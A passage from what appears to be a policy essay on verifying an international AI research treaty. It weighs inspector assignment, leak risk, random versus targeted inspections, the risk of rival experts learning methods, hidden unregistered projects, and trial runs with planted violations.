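How the inspectorate assigns its readers matters as much as how many it has. If 20 readers each see one project, a leak exposes one project, and the inspectorate can expect to lose about 0.1 projects a year. If all 20 see all ten projects, the chance of a leak is still 9.5% a year, but one leak could expose all ten, so the expected loss rises to nearly one project a year. The drawback of limiting each reader to one project is that nobody may notice when two laboratories are each working on half of the same banned system.

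Random selection also makes no use of helpful clues, such as an unexplained rise in a laboratory's electricity use. But if inspectors went only where they were suspicious, a careful cheat would avoid looking suspicious. Suppose the inspectorate spends five of its ten inspections on the 12 projects that look most doubtful and five on a random sample of the other 28. If two of those 28 were cheating, inspectors would have a 33% chance of selecting at least one of them. That is lower than the 44% chance with fully random selection, but the inspectorate can follow up its best leads.

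The leak figures are less reliable than the inspection figures. Leaks are not independent if the readers all use the same computer system and a spy breaks into it. The 0.5% figure also does not apply to an expert whose own government expects a full report.

### The case against a channel between rivals

A rival government is likely to believe only what its own experts have seen, but once they have seen a method, the rival has it. A secrecy agreement would not prevent this, because the rival may have sent its experts to bring the method home, whereas an ally usually has some interest in keeping a secret it receives.

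Managed access lets a chemical company hide its recipe, but inspectors of AI research often need to judge the recipe itself. Nobody could have known, without reading Heron's code, that it contained a restricted discovery. If the rival's expert reads the code, the rival gains a cheaper way to train models; otherwise, the rival has to take somebody else's word that Heron is harmless.

Moreover, the most serious cheating would involve projects that are never registered. A government that thought advanced AI would decide the balance of power might run its real project in secret and register a few harmless ones to look cooperative. It would then learn its rivals' methods while revealing nothing of value. The United States made a similar complaint in 2001 about the inspection protocol for biological weapons.

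This argument is convincing for methods that fit on a few pages, because a rival cannot inspect them without learning them. A treaty would do better to keep such methods out of the confidential disclosure channel, either by banning the research or by letting only a jointly staffed laboratory do it. Either rule would slow or prevent some useful safety work.

The argument is weaker for large training runs, where the rival can ask narrower questions, such as whether the laboratory trained the models it declared and whether those models account for its computing. The rival's expert can check the answers with fingerprints, reruns and electricity records while learning very little that would help the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site without learning how to build the bomb being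 tested.

Registration also makes secret projects easier to deal with once they are found. A government caught running a large unexplained project could otherwise claim that it was safety research, and the argument might last for months. If registration is required, the failure to register is itself a violation. The MIRI draft takes this approach, presuming that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Finding secret projects would still depend on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

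Rival governments could test much of this cheaply before agreeing to any treaty. Each side could register ten harmless projects on public models and secretly plant a violation in two of them. It could also give each of the other side's readers files containing a different false secret. After a year, both governments would know how many of the planted violations the inspectors had found and whether any of the false secrets had leaked.
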